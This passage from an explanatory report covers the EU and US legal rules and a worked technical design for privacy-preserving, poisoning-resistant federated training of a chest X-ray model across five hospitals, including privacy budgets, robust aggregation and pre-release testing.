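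The Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, amended the EU's AI Act and postponed its main duties for AI in medical devices by a year, to August 2028 (European Parliament and Council of the EU, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). A separate omnibus would amend the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) but is still a proposal. Member states agreed their negotiating position on it on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

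The main guidance on personal data comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities. Its Opinion 28/2024 (EDPB, 2024) explains when a trained model counts as anonymous. Its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) cover data in general, with the public consultation ending on 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

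| Text | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR | Binding |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding |
| AI Act: accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and data quality in medical devices | Law, but applies from 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act: use of sensitive data for bias checks | Binding |
| European Health Data Space | Law, but most rules on research use apply from March 2029 |
| EDPB opinion on AI models | Guidance |
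| EDPB guidelines on anonymisation | Draft guidance |
| Omnibus amending the GDPR | Proposal |
| US privacy and security rules under HIPAA | Binding |
| US device law on cybersecurity and planned changes | Binding |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on AI | Recommendations |

### Whether updates and models are personal data

The GDPR covers information about an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous information. If updates and models were anonymous, hospitals could exchange them freely. Otherwise, hospitals need a legal basis, contracts and security measures, and must answer patients' requests about the data.

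A model trained on patient records is not automatically anonymous. In the EDPB's opinion, it is anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting a patient's data from the parameters, and the likelihood of queries revealing them, even by accident, are both insignificant for every patient in the training data. Regulators have to consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. The opinion lists differential privacy among the techniques they should look for, along with tests against membership inference and reconstruction. Passing such a test shows resistance only to the attacks tested.

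The opinion also recommends documenting the ratio of training data to parameters. ResNet-50 trained on the five X-ray collections would have about 52 parameters per image, which gives it ample capacity to memorise details. Regulators may accept less testing for an internal model than for a public one. But every hospital in a federation holds the parameters, so restricting the model's outputs protects only against outsiders.

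Song and colleagues found that adversarial training often made membership inference easier, so it can weaken a claim of anonymity. Hospitals therefore need to run their privacy tests on the final, adversarially trained model.

Staff at the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, wrote a 2025 paper on federated learning with the Spanish regulator. They warn against assuming that updates are anonymous and advise hospitals to assess them case by case when designing the system, separately from the finished model. The paper is a technical description and does not represent EDPS policy.

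Under recent EU case law, whether data counts as personal depends partly on who holds it. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025, an EU agency had passed coded comments from bank shareholders and creditors to a consultancy that could not see their names. The EU's Court of Justice accepted that such data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. Stalla-Bourdillon, in *Between nuance and caution*, calls the judgment a landmark. The case concerned written comments and did not settle how the test for personal data applies to model updates.

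Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, a company that processes data on a hospital's instructions has to judge whether the data are personal from the hospital's perspective. If the updates are personal data for the hospital, they are also personal data for the company running its aggregation server, even if the company could not identify anyone. A hospital would struggle to argue that its updates are anonymous to itself, because it holds the records and could test which ones influenced an update. An institute that receives coded records and decides for itself how to use them can instead rely on its own perspective.

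Secure aggregation does not necessarily free the server's operator from these duties. The guidelines cite an earlier judgment in which an organisation shared legal responsibility for data it could not access, because it helped decide why and how others processed that data. Hospitals must also tell patients who will receive their data. In *EDPS v SRB*, the Court assessed this duty from the perspective of the organisation that collected the data, so a hospital cannot avoid it by showing that the recipient sees only anonymous information.

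The server's location matters too. If the Spanish hospital in the running example sent updates containing personal data to a server in the United States, the GDPR's rules on international transfers would apply. The hospital might then need standard contractual clauses approved by the European Commission.

Processing health data also requires one of the exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR, such as explicit consent or scientific research with legal safeguards. The EDPB's opinion does not analyse these exceptions, so following it does not by itself make training lawful.

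The proposed GDPR omnibus could have narrowed the definition of personal data. *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2026) reports that the Commission put its own reading of the judgment into the proposal, and that the Council rejected this approach in February. The October negotiating position keeps the existing definition, according to *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White). Hospitals should design for the current definition while negotiations continue.

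### How the AI Act joins medical device law

Software that helps doctors diagnose disease from X-rays is normally a medical device. Under the Medical Device Regulation, an independent assessor called a notified body usually has to examine it before hospitals can use it. That requirement also makes the software "high-risk" under the AI Act.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act under which most of the Act's duties would not apply directly. In the July 2026 regulation, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU left devices where they were, but told the Commission to specify by August 2027 where device law already provides equivalent protection and the AI Act's duties can therefore be limited. The duties described below could still become narrower before they apply. Emergency triage software is on a separate list of high-risk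 uses, for which the rules apply earlier, from 2 December 2027.

Article 15, which the omnibus did not change, requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Where appropriate, developers have to address:

- manipulated training data
- manipulated pretrained components
- inputs designed to cause mistakes
- attacks on confidentiality.

This list does not clearly cover a hospital that sends a false update. The hospital may not have changed any training data or pretrained component, and as an invited member it is not obviously an "unauthorised third party", Article 15's term for attackers. The list is not exhaustive, though, and a federation that did not guard against false updates would struggle to show that its model was robust.

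Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the developer has tested, so simply calling a model "robust" would not be enough. The instructions must also give the system's performance for particular groups of patients where appropriate.

Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Developers must also look for harmful biases and take measures against them. Datasets can meet these standards in combination, which helps federations. The Vietnamese collection does not need to represent every kind of patient if the five collections together represent the patients the model is intended for.

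A combined dataset that nobody can see is difficult to check. The European Union's paper suggests collecting statistical summaries and checking that each hospital converts and samples its data consistently. It also describes giving more weight to hospitals whose data resemble the others', on the grounds that similarity provides some assurance of quality. In medicine this could undermine Article 10, because a children's hospital with excellent records would look like a poor source of data.

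The notified body's assessment under device law will also cover the AI Act's requirements, so a developer does not need two separate approvals. Existing notified bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Device law already requires manufacturers to manage information security risks, so security work cannot wait until then.

The omnibus added a rule that products meeting the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. This will not help medical devices, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes them.

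An exemption lets hospitals avoid the notified body for devices they make for themselves, but one of its conditions is that the hospital does not transfer the device to another legal entity. A model that five separate hospitals build and share is hard to reconcile with that condition. The federation will usually need one organisation to take legal responsibility as the manufacturer and as the AI Act's "provider".

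### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, a 2025 regulation, will give researchers a common way to access health records across the EU. Researchers will apply to a national body for a permit and analyse the records in a secure computing environment. Permitted purposes include training and testing medical AI.

Researchers will be able to take only non-personal data out of these environments. If a federation trained inside several of them, the updates leaving in every round would have to be non-personal, and the regulation does not settle whether such updates are anonymous. In discussing a federated project on cancer in teenagers and young adults, Jacquemin (2025) considers the legal implications of federated learning under the new system still uncertain.

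Hospitals do not have to wait for these permits. The regulation appears to allow federations based on contracts, as long as each hospital has its own legal basis under the GDPR.

### HIPAA and the FDA

The US privacy rules under HIPAA, a 1996 health insurance law, apply to most hospitals and to companies that handle identifiable records for them. A hospital has two ways to show that data are no longer identifiable. It can remove 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and full-face photographs, as long as it does not actually know that what remains could identify someone. Or it can have an expert determine that the risk of an expected recipient identifying a patient is "very small". Under this second test, as in the European case law, the answer depends partly on who will receive the data.

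An update is a list of numbers with no obvious names or dates, so a hospital might argue that it passes the first test. Under the health department's guidance, knowing about published re-identification methods does not by itself count as actual knowledge of a risk. The argument is weak for language models, because Parampottupadam and colleagues recovered whole sentences of medical reports from hospitals' gradients. It is safer to treat updates as protected information and sign a business associate agreement, which HIPAA requires when a company handles such information for a hospital. If the training counts as research, the hospital usually also needs patients' authorisation or a waiver from a review board.

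The FDA regulates the finished device and does not approve federations as such. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act applies to devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. It requires manufacturers to have a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses, show reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and list the device's software components. A federation's server could count as a related system if it delivers updates to the device.

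The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices, issued as a draft in January 2025, lists data poisoning, altered inputs and the extraction of information from models among the threats to consider. It also recommends reporting performance for subgroups of patients. These are recommendations, so a manufacturer can propose another way to show that its device is safe and effective.

### Limits that no law sets

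The GDPR, HIPAA and the EDPB's opinion do not set an acceptable epsilon. In its guidance, the US health department expressly declines to put a number on a "very small" risk. Neither the AI Act nor US device law sets a minimum robust accuracy, a perturbation limit for tests, or a number of malicious hospitals that a federation must withstand.

Technical standards may eventually fill some of these gaps in Europe, because regulators will presume that a system meeting a harmonised standard complies with the corresponding part of the AI Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one such standard, on quality management, by October 2026.

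Until then, hospitals can at least translate epsilon into the kind of likelihood that regulators discuss. Suppose an attacker initially thinks there is a probability $p$ that a patient's record was in the training data. Ignoring δ, seeing the model can raise that probability to at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}p}{1-p+e^{\varepsilon}p}$$

A suspicion of 1% can rise to at most 2.7% with an epsilon of 1, 17% with an epsilon of 3 and 97% with an epsilon of 8. No text establishes that 2.7% is "insignificant", but a hospital could defend it much more easily than 97%. At an epsilon of 8, the guarantee adds almost nothing to the argument, and the hospital has to rely on attack tests and access controls.

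The calculation has to use epsilon for a whole patient, because the EDPB's draft guidelines define a record as all the values known to relate to the same individual, including images. For the patient with ten images in the earlier example, an image-level epsilon of 1 would let the attacker's suspicion rise from 1% to 99.6%.

### Looking for poisoned updates while keeping them hidden

Hospitals have a reason to inspect one another's updates under Article 15, but also a reason to hide their own under the GDPR's rules on data minimisation and security. The European Union's paper recommends checking individual updates for statistical anomalies to detect poisoning, and later recommends secure aggregation to protect confidentiality, but doesn't mention that ordinary secure aggregation prevents those checks. In the UK, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for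 implementing federated learning* (2024) also advises assessing both the risk that an attacker observes one participant's update and the risk that an attacker manipulates the model.

Neither duty is absolute. The GDPR requires security that is appropriate given the risk, the cost and the state of the art, and Article 15 requires measures against poisoning "where appropriate". This leaves room for several designs:

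- **Inspection by a trusted server.** The operator signs a data processing contract, restricts staff access and deletes individual updates after each round. The hospitals can also add noise before sending their updates, although this makes poisoning harder to detect.
- **Checks on hidden updates.** The hospitals use one of the specialised protocols described earlier and accept its limits and computing costs.
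- **Checks on the combined model only.** The server never sees individual updates, and each hospital tests the shared model on its own patients before accepting it. This is the weakest defence against a backdoor.

The hospitals should record why they chose one design over the others in a data protection impact assessment. The GDPR requires this assessment for processing that is likely to be high-risk, which training on health records at this scale usually is. The device's risk management file should explain the same choice in terms of patient safety. If the two documents assume different attackers, a regulator could reasonably question both.

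### Checking for bias without collecting sensitive labels

Auditing a model by ethnicity requires ethnicity data, which the GDPR treats as a special category and hospitals normally cannot use without an exception. Audits by age and sex face fewer legal obstacles because neither is a special category.

Article 4a of the AI Act, which the European Parliament and Council of the EU added in July 2026, provides an exception for detecting and correcting bias. It replaces a narrower rule that covered only the providers of high-risk systems. Hospitals that use such systems can now rely on the exception too, without waiting until 2028. A hospital can do so only if synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate. It must also control and document access to the data it uses, and delete that data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

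The most important condition for a federation is that no other party may receive or access the sensitive data. A hospital relying on Article 4a therefore cannot send a central auditor a table of patients' ethnicities and test results. But it can keep the labels and send only noisy counts of missed diagnoses for secure aggregation, as described earlier. The noise also matters legally, because a total that identifies someone is still personal data.

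The deletion rule also makes it harder to audit a model that the federation keeps updating, because a later version may introduce a new bias after the hospital has deleted the labels needed to detect it. The hospital could collect the labels again for each audit, or set a retention period that covers a planned series of audits and explain why the longer period is strictly necessary. Article 4a does not oblige a hospital that has never recorded ethnicity to start doing so. However, the provider of a high-risk system must still look for bias under Article 10, so it may need a separate study with patients who agree to supply the information.

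### Erasing a patient from a trained model

Article 17 of the GDPR gives patients a right to have their data erased in some circumstances, for example when they withdraw consent and the hospital has no other legal basis for processing it. Deleting an X-ray from the archive does not remove its influence on the model. Subtracting the hospital's old update would not remove it either, because later updates started from a model that the X-ray had already changed. With secure aggregation, the server does not have the old update to subtract. If the X-ray first entered training in round 10 of 300, exact removal would mean repeating 291 rounds at every hospital.

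The right to erasure does not apply to the final model if it is anonymous, and withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful. Article 17 also contains exceptions for public health, and for scientific research that erasure would make impossible or seriously impair. The research exception would be harder to rely on for a product in routine commercial use, or if the hospitals were about to retrain the model anyway. If the model contains personal data and no exception applies, a regulator can order erasure, which could affect the model itself.

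A practical compromise is to remove the patient's records from the local training data immediately, leave them out of all future training and retrain from an earlier saved model at the next scheduled update. The hospitals also have to delete old model versions that they no longer need for safety or legal reasons. None of the texts sets a retraining interval. The GDPR's usual one-month deadline for responding to a request still applies, so the hospital has to explain its decision to the patient even if the next update is months away.

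Differential privacy with a patient-level epsilon of 1 strengthens the case for waiting to retrain, but that case weakens as requests accumulate, because the epsilon for 50 patients together is 50. A federation could retrain early if the number of outstanding requests reaches a set limit.

Under the European Health Data Space, patients will be able to opt out of the use of their data for research at any time, but the opt-out will not affect permits that authorities have already issued. HIPAA gives patients no general right to erasure. A patient can revoke a research authorisation, but this does not affect what the hospital has already done in reliance on it.

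### Updating a model after approval

Federated learning makes it easy to keep improving a model as new patients arrive, but regulators assess a specific version of it. A retrained model can perform better on average but miss more disease at one hospital.

Section 515C of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application. The FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks. A federation might plan to retrain its model twice a year on new X-rays from the same hospitals and release each version only if it passes fixed tests of accuracy, resistance to altered inputs and performance in each patient group.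 Adding a hospital with a different kind of scanner, or using the model for a new disease, could fall outside that plan.

Similarly, under the AI Act, a system that continues to learn after approval does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider described and assessed in advance. The current Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent exemption, so the notified body may still have to approve a change that could affect safety or performance. The federation should agree with the notified body beforehand on which kinds of retraining need approval.

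In both systems, the hospitals can continue to exchange training updates while doctors use a fixed version, then test and release a new version under the agreed plan. An attacker's update would also have to pass these tests before it could affect patients.

A device on the EU market before August 2028 does not have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements until its design changes significantly. The regulation does not specify whether retraining the same network on new records counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

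Personalised models complicate change control because each hospital has a different version. The FDA's guidance allows plans for local changes, but the manufacturer has to explain how it will test and monitor them. Under the AI Act, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system on its own can become the provider, with all the provider's duties. The agreed plan therefore needs to cover local training too.

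Every new version also uses more of the privacy budget. If a patient's records contribute to four releases, each with a patient-level epsilon of 1, the simplest accounting gives a total of 4. The change plan should limit both this total and the loss of accuracy, because a version can pass every clinical test and still weaken the hospitals' claim that the model is anonymous.

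## A worked design for five hospitals

Allouah and colleagues argue in a position paper that no machine-learning system can deliver privacy, resistance to malicious participants and efficiency together if its designers assume the worst about everyone involved. They advise designers to choose two of these aims and state exactly how far they relax the third. Makers of self-driving fleets, for example, give up some privacy because cars have to exchange updates within a tenth of a second. Allouah and colleagues say that hospital federations usually give up resistance to poisoning, and they cite an experiment in which poisoning a tenth of the hospitals reduced a pneumonia classifier's accuracy from 85% to worse than chance.

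The theoretical support for this position covers only two of the three aims. The lower bound described earlier accounts for privacy and malicious participants but not computing time. On efficiency, Allouah and colleagues point out that the best known filters are slow, but someone may find a faster one, and the existing filters are not slow with only five hospitals.

Several systems also appear to contradict the position. When Xia and colleagues tested compressed updates at an epsilon of 4.5, accuracy on clothing pictures stayed within four points of the baseline under every attack except the label swapping described earlier. Allouah and colleagues report that CafCor's filter kept accuracy on handwritten digits at about 90% when a third of the participants flipped their labels, almost the same as without an attack.

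Each of these systems assumes a narrower threat than the worst case. Xia and colleagues protect single records rather than everything a participant holds. The CafCor test relied on a trusted server and an epsilon of 13.7. According to the position paper, such systems relax an assumption somewhere. This is true, but it also makes the paper's position hard to refute. The useful part for hospitals is the advice to write the assumptions down. They know their partners and sign contracts with them, so they can often justify assuming a narrower threat.

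The design below treats the five X-ray collections from the running example as five hospitals, the smallest with 15,000 images and the largest with 170,153. The resource estimates are illustrative and assume a network of 25 million parameters, one image per patient, 30 passes over the data and a computer that trains on 200 images a second.

### Threats first

The hospitals have to agree on the threats first, because every later choice depends on whom they trust. The position paper offers a template with five fields for this, used here to describe two federations. In the closed federation, members trust each other but not the company running the server. The open federation admits new members, any of whom might poison the model.

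| | Closed federation | Open federation |
|---|---|---|
| What attackers can do | The server operator studies every message; outsiders probe the released model and alter images | One hospital sends any update it likes; outsiders do the same as in the closed federation |
| Who may collude | Nobody shares secrets with the server | The malicious hospital may work with outsiders, but not with the server |
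| Whom the hospitals trust | Each other | The server operator, under contract and audit |
| Acceptable failure | A faulty update spoils a version, and tests stop its release | An attacker slows training, and tests stop the release of a damaged version |
| How the hospitals check | Attacks on the finished model, then tests at each site | The same, plus rehearsals in which each hospital in turn plays the attacker |

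Neither federation is protected against everyone. The closed one has no filter, so a hospital with badly labelled images can do as much harm as a saboteur. In the open one, a dishonest employee of the server operator could try to reconstruct images from the updates.

### The unit of privacy

Both federations protect individual patients but do not try to hide whether a hospital took part, because five hospitals cannot hide that and still train a usefully accurate model. At each training step, a hospital includes each patient with probability one in 15. If a patient has several images, the hospital picks one at random. Each patient then contributes at most one clipped gradient per step, so ordinary software that clips the gradient for each image gives a patient-level privacy guarantee.

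Each hospital samples the same fraction of its patients at each step, because using the same batch size everywhere would give the small hospital the weakest privacy guarantee. The average batch is 1,000 patients at the small hospital and 11,344 at the largest, and the five batches total 32,568 on average. Each hospital takes 450 steps to make 30 passes through its data.

The worked example by Abadi and colleagues gives a rough epsilon. They had a sampling fraction times the square root of the number of steps equal to 1, a noise multiplier σ of 4, a δ of 10⁻⁵ and an epsilon of 1.26. Here the first quantity is 1.41. With σ = 2.6 and a δ of one in a million, scaling their result gives

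$$\varepsilon\approx1.26\times1.41\times\frac{4}{2.6}\times\sqrt{\frac{\ln 10^{6}}{\ln 10^{5}}}\approx3$$

The hospitals would confirm this calculation with privacy accounting software before training. Real archives hold several images per patient, so they have fewer patients than the calculation assumes, which would raise epsilon if batch sizes stayed the same.

Ellrott and colleagues recommend recording the privacy budget and the expected loss of accuracy separately for each site, so that privacy protection does not burden hospitals with few resources the most. With equal fractions, the budget is the same at every site, but the loss of accuracy may still differ, and only tests can measure it.

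### Aggregation and the noise it requires

How much noise the federation needs depends on how far one patient can move the combined result. If that distance is at most Δ, the noise vector has a length of about

$$\sigma\sqrt{d}\,\Delta=2.6\times5{,}000\times\Delta=13{,}000\,\Delta$$

for $d$ = 25 million parameters. When the hospitals add up their clipped gradients and divide by 32,568, Δ is $C/32{,}568$, where $C$ is the clipping threshold. The noise then has a length of 0.40$C$. The true average gradient is at most $C$ long and usually much shorter, so even this is substantial at any single step, although it partly cancels over 450 steps.

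In the closed federation, the hospitals use secure aggregation and each adds half the full noise, so any four together supply all of it. The privacy guarantee therefore still holds if one hospital drops out of a round or subtracts its own noise from the sum. With all five present, the noise vector is slightly longer than necessary, at 0.45$C$. If two curious hospitals pooled what they knew, epsilon would rise to about 3.5.

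A hospital training alone with the same privacy guarantee would need much more noise. The small hospital's noise would be 13$C$ long, about 29 times as long as in the federation, and the largest hospital's would be 1.1$C$ long. Without privacy noise, large hospitals gained almost nothing on their own images by joining, but if they want to publish a private model, joining helps them because they need less noise.

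In the open federation, the server sees each hospital's exact average gradient, combines them by a robust rule and then adds the noise. The choice of rule changes the noise a great deal, because some rules give one patient at the small hospital far more influence than others:

| Rule | Most that one patient can move the result | Length of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Mean weighted by hospital size | $C/32{,}568$ | 0.40$C$ |
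| Centred clipping, then the weighted mean | $C/32{,}568$ | 0.40$C$ |
| Mean with equal votes | $C/5{,}000$ | 2.6$C$ |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one value at each end | $C/3{,}000$ | 4.3$C$ |
| Median | $C/1{,}000$ | 13$C$ |

One patient can change the small hospital's average by $C/1{,}000$. The trimmed mean can pass on a third of that change, and the median can pass on all of it. Under either rule, the smallest hospital determines the noise level for all five. Removing it would cut the trimmed mean's noise from 4.3$C$ to 1.1$C$, which gives the other four a perverse incentive to exclude the hospital that most needs them.

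The open federation uses centred clipping because it avoids this problem. Centred clipping limits how far each update can lie from a shared reference point. This never moves two updates further apart, so one patient has no more influence than before. The reference point can be the average of the last 20 published results. Those results already contain noise, so reusing them doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, and averaging reduces their noise to about 0.09$C$.

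Experiments by Xiang and colleagues offer some support. They compared four robust rules under hospital-level privacy, with 250 attackers among 1,000 participants. Only centred clipping and the trimmed mean gave a useful model, and only their noise shrank as the number of participants grew. The researchers preferred the trimmed mean, which makes sense when a thousand participants count equally. Nobody has tested centred clipping with patient-level noise on X-rays from five unequal hospitals.

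Under this rule, a malicious hospital's influence is proportional to its size, so it can gain influence by overstating how many patients it has. The federation should check patient numbers against hospital records before it fixes the weights. Even with accurate counts, the largest hospital would have 35% of the total weight. Clipping limits how far that hospital can move the model at each step, but not the direction.

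### Adversarial training and the computing bill

The hospitals start from a network already trained on public X-rays. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) reports that, for private medical image models, the kind of images used in pretraining matters more than the training method. The hospitals also freeze or replace batch normalisation, which would otherwise let one patient affect other patients' gradients.

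Each hospital then alters one in five of its sampled images, using ten PGD steps. It trains on either the original or the altered version of an image, never both in the same step. An altered image takes 11 times as much computation as an ordinary one, so the average is

$$0.8\times1+0.2\times11=3$$

Clipping each patient's gradient separately adds to this. *Towards Efficient and Scalable Implementation of Differentially Private Deep Learning* (Rodriguez Beltran, Tobaben and colleagues, 2024) measured the extra training time with Opacus, the most mature software for private training. ResNets took 4 to 8 times as long to train as without privacy, and vision transformers took 2.6 to 3.2 times as long. *JAX-Privacy* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer library on image networks of about 10 million and 100 million parameters, which took 2.1 and 2.4 times as long as with ordinary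 code. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) found a similar difference, with one pass over a set of small photographs taking about 60 seconds with DP-SGD and 30 seconds with a private method that does no clipping.

It would be wrong to multiply these figures by three. Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues found that most of the extra time went on computing separate parameter gradients for each image, which the PGD steps don't need. If clipping makes an ordinary training step $k$ times slower, the total is

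$$0.8k+0.2(10+k)=k+2$$

The table applies this to the largest hospital, where 30 ordinary passes take about seven hours:

| Images altered | No clipping | Efficient clipping ($k=2.4$) | Slow clipping ($k=8$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 hours | 17 hours | 57 hours |
| 20% | 21 hours | 31 hours | 71 hours |
| 100% | 78 hours | 88 hours | 128 hours |

When 20% of the images are altered, better clipping software would save 40 hours, while dropping PGD would save only 14. The small hospital needs about 3 to 6 hours of computing for the same 30 passes and spends the rest waiting. None of these papers timed clipping and PGD together, so the hospitals should run a short trial before they buy processors.

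A network of 25 million parameters at 4 bytes each makes a 100 MB message. The hospitals combine their gradients at every step, so each sends 45 GB and receives 45 GB over 450 rounds. At one gigabit per second, that takes about 12 minutes in all. Neither design uses encryption checks, which would add to it.

### How one change forces others

Suppose a hospital in the open federation stops trusting the server. If each hospital adds the full noise to its own update, the noise in the small hospital's update has length 13$C$. A clipping limit tight enough to restrain an attacker would then shrink that hospital's real contribution to almost nothing.

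The hospitals could encrypt their updates and have the server compute a trimmed mean without decrypting them. The position paper describes such a system, which needed more than two minutes per round for nine participants and 713,000 parameters. If the time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, 25 million would take about 70 minutes per round, or three weeks for 450 rounds. The trimmed mean would also need about 11 times as much noise as the weighted mean. It would be simpler to divide the server's work between two institutions that are unlikely to collude, although they could check only the length of each update.

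Lowering epsilon from 3 to 1 triples the noise in the closed federation, from 0.45$C$ to 1.3$C$. Tripling the number of patients at every hospital would restore the old level. So would training only a ninth of the parameters, or about 2.8 million, because the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters trained. But training fewer parameters reduces the network's capacity, and resisting altered images requires more capacity than ordinary classification. A stricter privacy budget may therefore force the hospitals to accept a smaller perturbation limit.

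If the hospitals in the closed federation reported once per pass instead of after every step, traffic would fall from 45 GB to 3 GB each way, but the noise in the average would roughly double. Half-strength noise protects a gradient only when secure aggregation combines it with the others at once, so a hospital that takes 15 steps on its own would have to add the full noise at each one. On a fast network, it is better to accept the extra traffic.

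### Tests before release

Mistakes in privacy code are hard to notice because a model trained with too little noise looks more accurate. McKenna and colleagues call this silent failure. A common mistake is to shuffle the records and work through them in fixed batches. This invalidates the privacy guarantee, because the accounting assumes that the software includes each patient independently at every step.

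The hospitals can look for such faults by planting artificial records, called canaries. They make 1,000, include each in the training data with a probability of one half, and then run a membership inference attack to guess which were included. At an epsilon of 3, the attack should classify at most 950 correctly on average. If it classifies 990 correctly, the code or the accounting is wrong. A result near 500 would be reassuring, but a better attack might still succeed. The hospitals should do this on public images first, since canaries can distort a clinical model.

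To test the model against altered images, the hospitals run PGD with more steps than in training and from several random starting points. They also run an attack that uses no gradients, and they report the worst result. The open federation also simulates poisoning attacks on public X-rays. Each hospital takes a turn as the attacker and sends reversed updates, updates that stay within the honest range, and a backdoor. The largest hospital needs the most attention because its updates have the most weight.

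Ellrott and colleagues propose a fairness audit that reports results for each site and each patient group with confidence intervals. It would also flag hospitals that contribute rare cases but get a model that works poorly for them, and stop aggregation if performance gaps exceed an agreed limit. That limit has to allow for chance. If the small hospital tests the model on 3,000 images, and 4.1% show a pleural effusion, it has 123 cases. A detection rate of 80% would then have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. If 5% of those cases were in children, the hospital would have only about six, far too few to judge how well the model detects effusions in children.

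In the open federation, automatic stopping also means a malicious member could halt training by reporting poor results. A poor result there should lead to an investigation, and the members should decide together whether to stop. Any results that leave a hospital also need their own noise and a share of the privacy budget.

### Release

The federation releases a version only if it passes these tests and no hospital would do clearly better with a model trained on its own patients. The small hospital may keep a personal version alongside the shared one. Ellrott and colleagues also advise rehearsing a return to an earlier model. In the closed federation, returning to an earlier model is the only way to remove a bad contribution, because the server has no access to the individual updates. In the open federation, the operator could keep individual updates for an investigation, but a stolen archive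 of exact updates would expose patients. A short retention period is a reasonable compromise.

A second training run of the same length on the same patients would raise the total epsilon to about 4.2. Someone who initially saw a 1% chance that a patient was in the data could then become up to 41% sure, compared with 17% after the first run. The hospitals should therefore decide at the start how many versions they expect to train.

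The position paper recommends publishing privacy, robustness and cost side by side, so that a good figure for one cannot hide a bad figure for another. It also asks for the loss of accuracy compared with an undefended model. The hospitals should measure that loss on public X-rays, because training an undefended model on their patients would create the leak they are trying to prevent. The report for each federation could fit on one page:

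| | Closed federation | Open federation |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy budget and unit | Epsilon of about 3 per patient, δ of one in a million, for one training run; holds against the server, outsiders and any one other hospital | The same figures; holds against outsiders and other hospitals, but not against the server |
| Attacks tested | Membership inference with canaries; PGD with many steps and restarts; an attack without gradients | The same, plus reversed updates, updates within the honest range and a backdoor, with each hospital as the attacker |
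| Accuracy given up | Clean and robust accuracy compared with an undefended model, on public X-rays | The same, with and without an attacker |
| Worst patient group | Share of ill patients missed, number of ill patients tested and margin of error | The same |
| Worst hospital | AUC and missed diagnoses, compared with that hospital's own model | The same, and how often the server shortened that hospital's updates |
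| Computing and traffic | 31 to 71 hours at the largest hospital; 45 GB sent and 45 GB received by each | The same, plus the server's filtering |
| What remains unprotected | Poisoning or faulty data from a member; whether a hospital took part; alterations beyond the tested limit | Individual updates, if the server operator is dishonest or hacked; slow poisoning and backdoors that the tests miss; whether a hospital took part; alterations beyond the tested limit |
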